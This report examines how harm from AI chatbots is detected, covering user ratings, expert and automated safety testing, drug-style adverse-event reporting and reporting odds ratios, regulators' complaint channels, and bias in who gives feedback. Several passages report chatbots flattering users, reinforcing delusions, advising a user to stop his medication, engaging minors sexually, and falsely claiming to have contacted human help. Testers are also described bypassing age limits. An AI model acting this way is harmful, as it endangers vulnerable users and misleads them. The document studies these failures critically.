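Lack of expertise can't explain this result, because the same clinicians supplied the preferences and the safety scores. A doctor could prefer one answer overall and still mark it as the more harmful of the two. Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the preferences than harmlessness and accuracy did. This is probably the best recent evidence that people's preferences measure something other than safety. Members of the public, who know less medicine, are unlikely to be better at picking the safer response. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) makes a similar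 criticism of LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between two responses. It describes such votes as favouring apparent helpfulness while only weakly constraining correctness, honesty and safety.

### What expert testers do

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media and technology for families, tests AI products with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab. For *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), testers tried Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion apps. They easily bypassed the age limits, drew the chatbots into sexual role-play and got advice that could be deadly. Common Sense Media rated such apps "Unacceptable" for anyone under 18.

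The experts were late to examine Replika's sexual messages, which reviewers had complained about since 2017. But the experts could test several products with similar requests and look for dangers before they harmed a user.

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) shows their method more clearly. It covers five apps that offer young people emotional support. Between January and April 2026, five researchers and evaluators exchanged more than 3,100 messages with the apps, using test accounts for users aged 8 to 15. They began with everyday troubles such as school stress and moved on to 13 conditions, including eating disorders, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. In some conversations the simulated user stated the problem outright. In others the signs built up gradually, or the user admitted to something and then took it back. The psychiatrists read every transcript and judged whether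 the app had recognised the danger and responded properly.

Two of the apps, Sonar and Alongside, reach students through their schools. When testers simulated a crisis, a person contacted the account's guardian and the school within 15 minutes. Sonar's risk was rated "Minimal" and Alongside's "Low", while the consumer version of Wysa, which anyone can download, was rated "Unacceptable" for teenagers.

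User reviews would probably not have revealed these problems. Few users will trigger the crisis procedure, and those who do can't be expected to time it. In one test, Alongside labelled a disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None" on the counsellor's screen, which students don't see. The psychiatrists also objected to replies that a user might welcome. For example, constant reassurance can reinforce obsessive-compulsive disorder, because treatment works by withholding it.

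This kind of test can find a serious failure, and one is enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens to real users. Common Sense Media says it did not measure long-term effects on teenagers' mental health. It also accepts funding from industry, including some makers of the products it evaluates, though it says companies have no influence over the results.

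### How much experts can cover

Five people needed about 15 weeks to assess five apps, and they published ratings for only three. At that pace they would assess about 17 apps a year, while Common Sense Media says there are thousands of mental health and wellness apps in the app stores.

A single app can contain far more than one team could examine. Character.AI hosts tens of millions of user-created characters, each with its own personality. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, trained raters needed an average of 55 minutes to evaluate a chatbot. One of those chatbots, Character.AI's "Psychologist", had already held 176 million conversations. At 55 minutes each, evaluating ten million characters would take one person about 4,600 years of full-time work.

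Software can do part of this work. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six people at two stages of a suicidal crisis, thinking about suicide and planning it. It held ten conversations with each of eight chatbots for every person and stage, 960 in all. A second model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for harmful behaviour, such as encouraging the plan or discouraging professional help. Replika and three Character.AI characters averaged 15.1 instances per 20-turn conversation, compared with 12.0 for Grok 4.3, 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5.

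Differences that large probably reflect the products even if the judging model makes many mistakes, but it is harder to tell how many it makes. Six human experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but their review did not test how GPT-5.4 had applied them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports a direct check on a similar system, in which 27 clinicians scored 488 simulated exchanges and their scores correlated with the AI judge's at 0.49. This is only moderate agreement, though clinicians may not agree with one another much better.

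A test result, automated or not, applies to the version tested. Liao and colleagues call their findings a snapshot because companies update companion apps without publishing version numbers. Products can also disappear. Earkick left Apple's store while Common Sense Media was testing it, and Youper left both major stores shortly after the company received the preliminary findings. When Levine and colleagues rated apps in 2018, only 37 of the 137 they had evaluated about two years earlier were still available and eligible. Reviews have an advantage here because users keep writing them after every update, at no cost to anyone else.

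### Where experts disagree

Safety testing also depends on experts agreeing about what is safe. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, after 90 minutes of practising together with the scoring guide. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities scored, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Responses about suicide were among the most disputed.

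The psychiatrists applied different standards. One of the eight qualities they rated was how clearly a response acknowledged the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot said that it was an AI and not a professional, while another was satisfied if it recommended professional help. When the more lenient of the two gave a response 4 out of 5, the stricter one gave it 2 in 96% of cases. More raters would not necessarily help. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that when the researchers polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference, their answers split almost evenly. Nina Vasan, one of the study's authors, directs the Brainstorm lab that works with Common Sense Media, so the problem presumably affects Common Sense Media's ratings too.

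These figures probably make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. If most responses are of similar quality, raters have little real variation to agree about. The typical psychiatrist's score was also only about half a point from the group's average on a five-point scale. And some of Common Sense Media's findings require no clinical judgment, since people without psychiatric training can tell that a chatbot should not have a sexual conversation with a child.

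Unreliable expert scoring can only partly explain why star ratings fail to match expert scores. Errors in the expert scores multiply the true correlation by the square root of the scores' reliability. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the pooled reliability for a single psychiatrist was 0.27, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √0.27 ≈ 0.26. Even reliability that low would not produce the zero correlation that Hyzy and colleagues found, and their yes-or-no questions were probably more reliable.

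Experts agree much more closely about things they can observe directly. In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026), three psychologists checked six apps for features such as a hotline number that the user can tap to call, and they agreed closely (kappa = 0.87). Levine and colleagues' raters also agreed more about technical content (0.60) than about health content (0.31), which included the potential for harm.

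Checking an app's visible features can still give a very different result from testing it in conversation. Wysa ranked first among the six apps Knysh and Pohrebniak assessed, in the same year that Common Sense Media found it unacceptable for teenagers. The results are compatible, because an app can make its hotline easy to find and still fail to detect that a teenager needs it. But a school that read only one assessment could easily make the wrong choice.

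Experts can also miss problems that develop slowly. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite testing it first, and Common Sense Media found that general chatbots' safeguards weaken in long conversations, which testers cannot detect from single replies. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study gave the example of a chatbot that tells someone "you're doing fine". The reply may seem kind to the user and harmless to an expert, but it may delay treatment for years.

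## The case for structured reports of harm in place of open reviews

In March 2025 a mother in Utah, who had been unable to find a phone number for OpenAI, complained to the FTC about ChatGPT. She said it was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. A relative can notice a slow crisis like this, which expert testers are unlikely to see. But her complaint, one of several that Gizmodo published, doesn't include which version of ChatGPT her son used, exactly what it wrote or what happened to him afterwards.

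Supporters of structured reporting want accounts like hers to reach someone with a duty to act on them. They think an open text box, whether in an app store or on a government website, wastes much of what harmed people and their families know.

### What a usable report contains

A report should record at least the product version, the conversation and the outcome. The version lets an investigator check whether complaints began after an update. The conversation shows whether the chatbot wrote what the user remembers, and what it was replying to. The outcome shows whether a reply upset someone for an evening or came shortly before a hospital stay.

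Structured reporting suits AI products better than medicines in one way. A chatbot company usually has a log of the conversation, whereas nobody records what a pill does inside a patient. A user who lets an investigator read that log gives better evidence than most patients can.

Users can easily lose the log, though. One parent talked to ChatGPT after a son's funeral and complained that it had confessed to making a joke about sexually assaulting a child. According to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, the parent was so appalled that they immediately deleted the app and every conversation, keeping only screenshots. The version can be just as hard to recover, since Liao and colleagues found that companies update companion apps without publishing version numbers. A form should probably ask for the date and time and let the developer look up which model was running.

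A complete report can still be wrong. Gizmodo published a complaint from Washington that gives the conversation's date, length (57 minutes and 71 exchanges) and model (GPT-4-turbo), along with the symptoms that followed. It also describes itself as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote some or all of it. Someone would have to read the log to learn whether the chatbot had spent most of an hour assuring the user that they were not hallucinating.

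### How drug side-effect reporting works

Medicine has the best-known system of this kind. In the United States, patients and doctors may report a suspected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report it, and must do so within 15 days if the reaction is serious and unexpected. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction. Staff then assign the reaction a term from a standard medical dictionary, so they can count reports of the same illness together even when people describe it in different words. In the European Union, national regulators and drug companies send their reports to EudraVigilance, a shared database maintained by the European Medicines Agency.

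The FDA used to process about six million reports a year on drugs, cosmetics, medical devices and other products in seven separate databases. In March 2026 it began moving them into a single system that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly (FDA, 2026).

Analysts search reports for a drug and a reaction that appear together unusually often. They check whether doctors and regulators already know of the link, and clinicians read the individual reports to see whether the drug is a plausible cause. If it is, researchers can study the link with better data.

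A few reports can be enough to raise a suspicion of harm, which a comparison can then test. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* recounts a case from 1959, when a doctor named Sutherland described three newborns who had turned grey and died after injections of the antibiotic chloramphenicol. He hoped that other doctors would publish what they had seen. In the same year, another team's comparison supported the suspicion by finding the ashen colour more often in newborns given the drug than in those given other antibiotics or none.

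A doctor can easily notice three deaths among newborns in their care, but regulators need software to pick out which combinations of drug and suspected side effect to review in a database of millions of reports. According to PharmTech, the EMA tested such a method and found that it could have detected problems earlier than routine monitoring did in about 54% of the cases where there was an important side effect.

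### The reporting odds ratio

One common method, the reporting odds ratio, compares how often a given kind of harm appears in reports about one product with how often it appears in reports about all the others. In an invented example, an authority has 400 complaints about chatbot A, 40 of which concern delusions, and 6,000 about all other chatbots, 60 of which concern delusions.

| | Delusions | Anything else |
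|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 40 | b = 360 |
| All other chatbots | c = 60 | d = 5,940 |

reporting odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d) = (40 / 360) / (60 / 5,940) = 11

The odds that a complaint concerns delusions are 11 times as high for chatbot A as for the others. If chatbot A's 400 complaints had the same mix as the other chatbots' complaints, about four would have been about delusions.

Small counts can produce large ratios by luck, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data:

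ln(11) ± 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/360 + 1/60 + 1/5,940)

Converting back from logarithms gives a range of about 7.3 to 16.6. A common rule in drug safety is to investigate further if the lower end is above 1 and there are at least three reports (some analysts require five), and Chatbot A easily meets both conditions.

An inquiry is justified because chance is a poor explanation for 40 complaints where four were expected, and because a first look takes little work. One person could read all 40 in a day, remove duplicates and ask the developer for the conversations. If most of the complaints came from the same version, the developer could examine that version first.

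### Why a high ratio does not prove cause

A news story about chatbot A and delusions could produce a high ratio by itself, by prompting complaints from readers who would not otherwise have made them. Specialists call this notoriety bias. If 30 of the 40 complaints came only because of such a story, the ratio without them would be (10 / 360) / (60 / 5,940), or 2.75. That would still pass the usual test but would be a much weaker reason for concern. Chatbot A might also attract more users who were already ill, perhaps because its maker advertises it as a source of emotional support.

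The ratio also depends on complaints that have nothing to do with delusions. Suppose chatbot A's developer repairs a faulty billing page and half of the chatbot's 360 other complaints disappear. The ratio doubles to 22, although users' mental health has not changed. If a billing fault instead raised those 360 complaints to 3,600, the ratio would fall to 1.1 and the 40 complaints about delusions would no longer stand out. This is a danger for AI products because subscriptions cause so many complaints.

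No one can convert the ratio into a risk either, because the 40 complaints might come from a million users or a hundred million. The FDA warns that its own reports cannot be used to estimate how often a side effect occurs. It adds that the reports include duplicates, that nobody has confirmed them medically, and that the patient's illness or another drug may have caused the reported effect.

Even experts who examine a case closely can blame the wrong cause. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators, who did not know which patients were taking the drug, attributed five deaths to the treatment. Three of the five patients had been taking a placebo. A psychiatrist who reads a troubling chat log faces the same difficulty, since the log doesn't show what would have happened to the user without the chatbot.

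### Complaints about ChatGPT to the FTC

The closest real data on chatbots and delusions come from complaints to the FTC. Wired obtained 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the agency received between January 2023 and August 2025. In at least seven, people alleged that the chatbot had caused severe delusions or a personal crisis (B2B News, 2025). The 93 complaints that Gizmodo obtained come from roughly the last year of the same period, so the two sets presumably overlap.

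Seven complaints are enough to justify a closer look but too few for a useful odds ratio, which would also require someone to sort the complaints about other chatbots in the same way. Caridad, a counsellor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that one, two or five cases could not establish a direct link, but that the combination of AI, mental illness and social stress called for close study.

The complaints go into Consumer Sentinel, a database built mainly to help law enforcement find fraud. It received 6.5 million reports in 2024, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). The FTC does not verify reports or intervene in individual disputes, and it deletes reports after five years. Its staff look for patterns, such as similar phone calls, text messages, websites and payment methods (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). This works well against a scammer who uses the same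 phone number on many people, but reports from seven people with different delusions have no such detail to link them.

Only law enforcement agencies can search the database. OpenAI, which could look up the conversations and change the model, has no access to it. The mother in Utah wanted help stopping the chatbot's advice to her son, but the system she wrote to does not provide such help. Another person wrote to the FTC a second time because they had received no confirmation number for the first complaint, according to the documents FedScoop published.

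Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Human Line, a support group for people affected by chatbot-related crises, has around 200 members. Some went through a crisis themselves, and others are friends or relatives of someone who did. The worst cases they describe involve involuntary hospital stays, disappearances and deaths. The group isn't limited to ChatGPT or to Americans, so its membership can't be compared directly with the seven complaints to the FTC, but it suggests that many affected people never filed one.

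### Signs of crisis in OpenAI's own logs

OpenAI can check ChatGPT conversations for problems without waiting for anyone to complain. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society puts the two groups, which may overlap, at 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

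These numbers are far larger than seven complaints in two and a half years, but they measure signs of illness in chats, whether or not the chatbot caused any harm. Someone planning suicide may have been in crisis before opening the app, and the chatbot may have persuaded them to call a helpline. Among 800 million people, many would be psychotic or suicidal in any week even if ChatGPT did not exist. To find out whether ChatGPT makes them worse, researchers would have to follow users over time or compare them with similar people who don't use it.

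The estimates are also sensitive to detector error. A detector that wrongly flagged seven users in every 10,000 would produce a figure of 0.07% even if no user had psychosis or mania. OpenAI gives no error rate for its detector and warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Still, far more people could be harmed than complain, even if ChatGPT harms very few of the users flagged. If it had seriously worsened the condition of one in a thousand of the 560,000 people flagged for psychosis or mania in one week, that would be 560 people, 80 times as many as the seven complaints.

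A company with such logs still needs reports, because a log ends when the user closes the app. If he then stops taking his medication, the log won't show it unless he mentions it later, and his mother may be the only other person who knows. The company also decides what to look for in the logs and what to publish. A structured report could match an outcome that a relative witnessed to the conversations that came before it.

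### How much goes unreported

A good form helps only if people fill it in. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had used intensive methods to find side effects, and calculated the percentage that had never reached a reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. In the terms used earlier, the typical system had a recall of 6%.

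Even serious side effects mostly went unreported. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4%, or about 27, were reported to the national monitoring programme.

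If the FTC heard about 6% of crises involving ChatGPT, seven complaints would represent about 117 people. The true share is probably much smaller. Doctors learn about side-effect reporting through their work, but few chatbot users would think to report a delusion to a consumer protection agency, and someone having one may believe that nothing is wrong.

The reports that do arrive are often incomplete. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that the fields it examined were 30% complete in the Canadian and American databases, 40% in the British one and 51% in the Danish one. An American study, which checked only for age, sex, date and at least one medical term, found that 86.2% of reports sent directly by consumers and health professionals were complete, compared with 41.4% of those sent by manufacturers. The manufacturers' legal duty to report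 therefore doesn't guarantee useful reports, and a short form may get better answers than a long one.

Some kinds of uneven reporting don't affect the odds ratio. If chatbot A's users are twice as likely as other people to complain about anything, a and b both double and the ratio remains 11. If people everywhere are ten times less likely to report a delusion than a billing error, a and c shrink by the same factor and the ratio is again unchanged. The ratio becomes biased when delusions linked to one product are more likely to be reported than delusions linked to another, as can happen after a news story. A star average doesn't cancel out any of the bias in who leaves feedback.

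Reporting systems also do badly with harms that have many other causes. People readily notice a rare reaction that almost always comes from a drug, but they are much less likely to suspect a drug when a patient has a heart attack, because heart attacks are common. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites research showing that health records and insurance claims could have revealed the heart attack risk of rofecoxib, a painkiller, about four years before side-effect reports did. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts also have many other causes, so reports about chatbots may work best for more unusual harms, such as a chatbot telling many users that it has contacted a human helper when it hasn't.

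### Where people can report AI harm

No AI regulator runs a reporting system on the scale of the FDA's. As of late 2026, someone who wants to report harm from an AI product can choose from several partial substitutes.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, accepts submissions from anyone. It defines incidents broadly, and its examples include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that leads to an innocent person's arrest. Editors decide what to include, and no company or authority has to respond. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1,618. Eleven of the new incidents concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks.

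The additions reflect the editors' work more than trends in harm. Atherton explains that many of the new entries come from Kosovo because the editor searched for older reports there, and warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. At least eight of the eleven chatbot cases date from July 2025 or earlier, so they entered the database ten months or more after the event. Researchers can use the collection to find precedents, but it is too slow to alert developers to problems with a recent update.

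The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers cases from news stories and uses AI to classify them. It was still adding cases at the end of October 2026. An event counts as an incident if AI has led to harm, and as a hazard if AI could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor lists students' use of smart glasses to cheat in exams as an incident, and a contract for AI-assisted mine detection as a hazard on the grounds that the system might malfunction. A harmed user's case enters this record only if a journalist writes about it, and again nobody has to respond.

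California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where both developers and members of the public can file confidential reports of "critical safety incidents", according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers must report within 15 days, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review reports from the public, so nobody has to read a report from a harmed user. That wording is understandable, since an open portal will attract mistaken and false reports, perhaps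 including some sent by AI agents.

Most harmed users would have nothing to report under this law. It mainly covers catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California Legislature describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its definition of a critical safety incident also covers a developer's loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. A chatbot that worsened one man's delusions would almost certainly not qualify. The public cannot obtain companies' reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), so outsiders will learn little about the incidents that do qualify. The state must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

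The EU AI Act comes closer to the medical model, at least on paper. From August 2026, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain under Article 85 to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. The authority must take complaints into account in its monitoring, but the Act sets no deadline for answering them. A complaint must allege a breach, so harm alone is not enough. For example, if a companion app had drawn a man into a delusion, his family might argue that the app broke the Act's ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

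Companies have stricter duties under Article 73. The provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must report any serious incident to the authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider must then investigate, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in many cases until December 2027. Most general chatbots and companion apps would not count as high-risk. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, a duty the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

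None of these channels sends a user's account and the conversation itself to the company that can fix the fault. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that comes much closer, modelled on computer security, where outside researchers routinely report software faults to the companies responsible. Anyone who found a flaw in a general-purpose AI system could describe it on a standard form, including the version affected and how to reproduce the problem. Developers would accept reports about safety as well as security, and promise not to sue or ban people who had investigated in good faith. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every company whose models might share the flaw, since a request that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often gets past another's.

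The proposal is not binding, so companies can decide whether to take part and what to do with the reports they receive. It also works better for harms that are easy to reproduce. A researcher can write down the request that makes a chatbot give instructions for a weapon, and an engineer can quickly test it. The mother in Utah could not have reproduced weeks of her son's conversations, and her report would have depended on whether he agreed to share them.

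## Who leaves feedback and who stays silent

App-store reviews, thumbs-down buttons and reporting forms are all voluntary, and very few people use them. The analytics company unitQ (2026) counted 171,305 reports about ChatGPT on the two main app stores in the 30 days to 9 November 2026. ChatGPT already had more than 800 million weekly users a year earlier, so fewer than one user in 4,000 posted a report that month. An even smaller sample could be very informative if it were representative, but people who volunteer reviews usually differ from other users.

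### Why ratings pile up at both ends

Amazon's ratings for a typical product form a rough J shape on a chart, with a small group at one star, few in the middle and a great many at five. *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007) reports this pattern in ratings of books, DVDs and videos. It appeared even among products that averaged three stars, so that average usually meant that some buyers loved the product and others hated it. The researchers then ran an experiment that required every participant to rate one randomly chosen product. Those ratings formed roughly a bell curve, and their mean was significantly lower than the same product's mean on Amazon.

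Hu and colleagues explain the difference by two kinds of selection. The first, acquisition bias, raises the average because people mostly buy things they expect to like, so many who would have given two stars never buy the product or rate it. The second, often called extremity bias, thins out the middle of the scale because buyers with strong feelings are more likely to write a review.

Acquisition bias is probably weaker for a free chatbot than for a book, because people can try it without paying. The bias may be strong for companion apps, since someone who finds the idea of an artificial girlfriend ridiculous is unlikely to install one.

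People with moderate opinions may also drop out before writing a review. Someone who had an ordinary hotel stay may mean to review it and then forget, which is less likely if they found bedbugs. *Extremity Bias in Online Reviews* describes a large field experiment in which a travel website emailed customers to ask for a review, without offering a reward, and the reviews became less extreme. The earlier lack of moderate reviews was therefore not just due to a lack of people with moderate opinions. Further analysis found evidence that these people gain less from writing reviews and also leave the pool of potential reviewers sooner, which the researchers call attrition.

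Early buyers are unusual in another way. In the model that Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, tested on Amazon book reviews, each person has a liking x for what they can see before buying, such as the author's name, and a later judgment q of the product's quality. The people with the highest x buy first. If ρ is the correlation between x and q, and σ is the spread of each,

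bias in early ratings = ρ × (σ_q / σ_x) × (mean x of early buyers − mean x of everyone)

If early buyers are one standard deviation keener than average, judgments of quality have a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, and the correlation ρ between keenness and judged quality is 0.5, the first ratings will average 0.4 stars too high. The average will then fall as ordinary buyers arrive, even though the product has not changed. The bias can also be negative. Li and Hitt suggest that early buyers of games tend to forgive defects, while early buyers of some commercial software are especially sensitive to them.

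An AI product's first users may know how to check an answer or abandon a conversation that has gone wrong. Later users may be younger or lonelier, or may not know that chatbots make things up. A developer who watches the ratings closely only in the first month could therefore miss problems that affect these more vulnerable users.

The J shape is also common outside Amazon. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) compiled over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that most platforms had highly polarised ratings. Ratings were more polarised where customers were choosier about which products to review. Consistent with this, *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) found that Yelp users with fewer than five restaurant ratings mostly gave five stars or one, whereas the averages of more frequent raters peaked at four.

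### What a prompt or a weekend changes

People who volunteer reviews don't seem to be typical customers, since ratings are higher when retailers ask for reviews. Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, compared prompted and unprompted ratings using 238,809 reviews from four online retailers. Customers who wrote after receiving an email gave an average of 4.3 stars, and those who wrote unprompted gave 3.88. Prompted ratings were up to half a star higher.

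The twentieth prompted review of a product was about as favourable as the first, but unprompted ratings fell by an average of 0.0125 stars with each review, or about a quarter of a star by the twentieth. Some of the decline may come from reviewers reacting to earlier reviews, which unprompted reviewers could see before writing but customers prompted by email could not.

The emails asking for reviews did not noticeably change how many people wrote unprompted or what ratings they gave. They added reviews from a more contented group. This helps a shopper who wants to know what most customers think, but someone looking for harm may learn more from the unprompted reviews, which were also nearly twice as long, at 300 characters against 160.

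The day of the week also affects who writes reviews. *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 400 million reviews on 33 platforms and found lower ratings at weekends on 26 of them. The share of reviews with three stars or fewer was 6% higher in relative terms, so a weekday share of 20% would rise to 21.2% at weekends. On most platforms, this was mainly because different people were writing. Those who reviewed only at weekends gave lower ratings, mentioned friends and family less often and had fewer friends on the platforms. Review requests sent at weekends also brought in more negative reviews than those sent on weekdays.

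The effect is small, but it can be larger than the signals a safety analyst looks for. Complaints of harassment, for example, made up 0.52% of Replika's reviews, less than half the 1.2-point difference between weekdays and weekends. An analyst who sees low ratings rise on a Saturday should compare them with earlier Saturdays before suspecting the latest update.

### A bias that can run either way

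A hypothetical app has 10,000 users. It pleases 7,000 of them, and 6% of those write a review. Another 2,500 are indifferent, and 1% of them write one. The app harms the remaining 500. The table shows what happens if 1% of the harmed users write reviews, and if 12% do. For the star averages, pleased users give five stars, indifferent users three and harmed users one.

| | All users | Reviews if 1% of the harmed write | Reviews if 12% of the harmed write |
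|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 7,000 | 420 | 420 |
| Indifferent | 2,500 | 25 | 25 |
| Harmed | 500 | 5 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 450 | 505 |
| Harmed, as a share of the total | 5% | 1.1% | 11.9% |
| Star average | 4.30 | 4.84 | 4.43 |

The true rate of harm is 5% in both cases, but anyone who took the reviews at face value would estimate about 1% in one and about 12% in the other. The reviews would match the true rate only if about 4.7% of harmed users wrote reviews, the same as the average for everyone else.

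The star average is too high in both cases, even when harmed users write twice as often as pleased ones. Most indifferent users, who would have lowered the average, don't leave ratings. An app can therefore have both an inflated star average and an inflated share of alarming reviews.

The notoriety bias that follows a news story could also raise the share of harmed reviewers from 1% to 12% with no change in the product. For AI products, nobody seems to have measured how much more or less often harmed users write reviews than other users do, so an analyst usually can't tell which column is closer to the truth.

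### Who presses the buttons

People rarely rate an AI's responses, even though it takes only a second. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and 2% of conversations contained any rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found that users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. The hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

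Some users put their feedback into words instead. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only about 4% contained feedback, often as vague as "wrong". Based on interviews with 16 regular chatbot users, the paper identifies four barriers to good feedback, one of which is that users often can't verify an answer.

The best evidence on how much the buttons miss comes from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of the chatbot's users gave some feedback and that they rated about 4.5% of its messages, far more than in the later products. Paid reviewers also judged samples of the messages, including ones that users had not rated, so recall can be estimated.

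Users gave a thumbs-down to about 56,000 messages. The reviewers' judgments imply that about 29,000 of those were bad, along with 462,000 messages that nobody had rated and 5,000 that users had liked:

recall = 29,000 / (29,000 + 462,000 + 5,000) ≈ 6%

The reviewers agreed that about half of the messages users reported were bad. Most of the bad messages were harmless nonsense or ignored what the user had just said, so users may not have thought them worth reporting. But users reported offensive messages no more reliably. The reviewers considered 1.1% of all messages inappropriate, while users flagged 0.1% as inappropriate, and the reviewers saw nothing wrong with nearly half of those. Reviewers can be wrong, and a message that looks fine to a stranger may upset the person who received it, but the gap is too wide for such disagreements to explain most of it.

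People who leave feedback differ from typical users. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of them men and most under 35. Daily users were more likely to press the thumbs buttons, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to write comments. Few of the 152 who had written comments did so mainly to raise a social or ethical concern, the least common of the listed motives, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful output when it launched ChatGPT. The 78 respondents who had given no feedback most often said they hadn't known they could. Cooper and Zafiroglu sought out people who had given feedback and ran the survey within six months of the launch, so later users may differ.

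In-app feedback can also make a product look better or worse than it is, and the direction is hard to predict. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), 76% of the sampled ratings of Anthropic's Claude from October 2024 and 73% of those from November were thumbs-up. BlenderBot's users split almost evenly. Google's developers expressed displeasure in about 7% of the messages they typed to the assistant and pleasure in about 1%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a commercial system with only 34% positive feedback, although its estimated true quality was 83%. If the estimate is right, dissatisfied users were about nine times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

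### People whom feedback misses

Selection bias in feedback matters more for safety than for shopping because some harms make their victims less likely to report them. Unlike a buyer whose toaster breaks, a man whose chatbot has convinced him that he is a prophet sees nothing to complain about and may give it five stars.

Children have their own reasons not to complain. A 12-year-old who lied about her age to use a companion app would have to admit the lie to explain why the chatbot's messages were inappropriate for her. She may also worry that her parents will take away her phone. The 21 self-declared minors among Replika's harassment complainants were probably a small share of those affected, but the exact share is unknown.

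Some people leave no feedback because they have already stopped using the product. Nam and colleagues found that developers who did not return to Google's assistant in the second month had expressed more negative feelings in the first than those who did, though the correlation was weak (0.15). At Meta, Han and colleagues found that people who gave more thumbs-down on their first day were less likely to be active a week or two later. The buttons therefore collect less and less from dissatisfied users, and feedback may become more positive because they have left.

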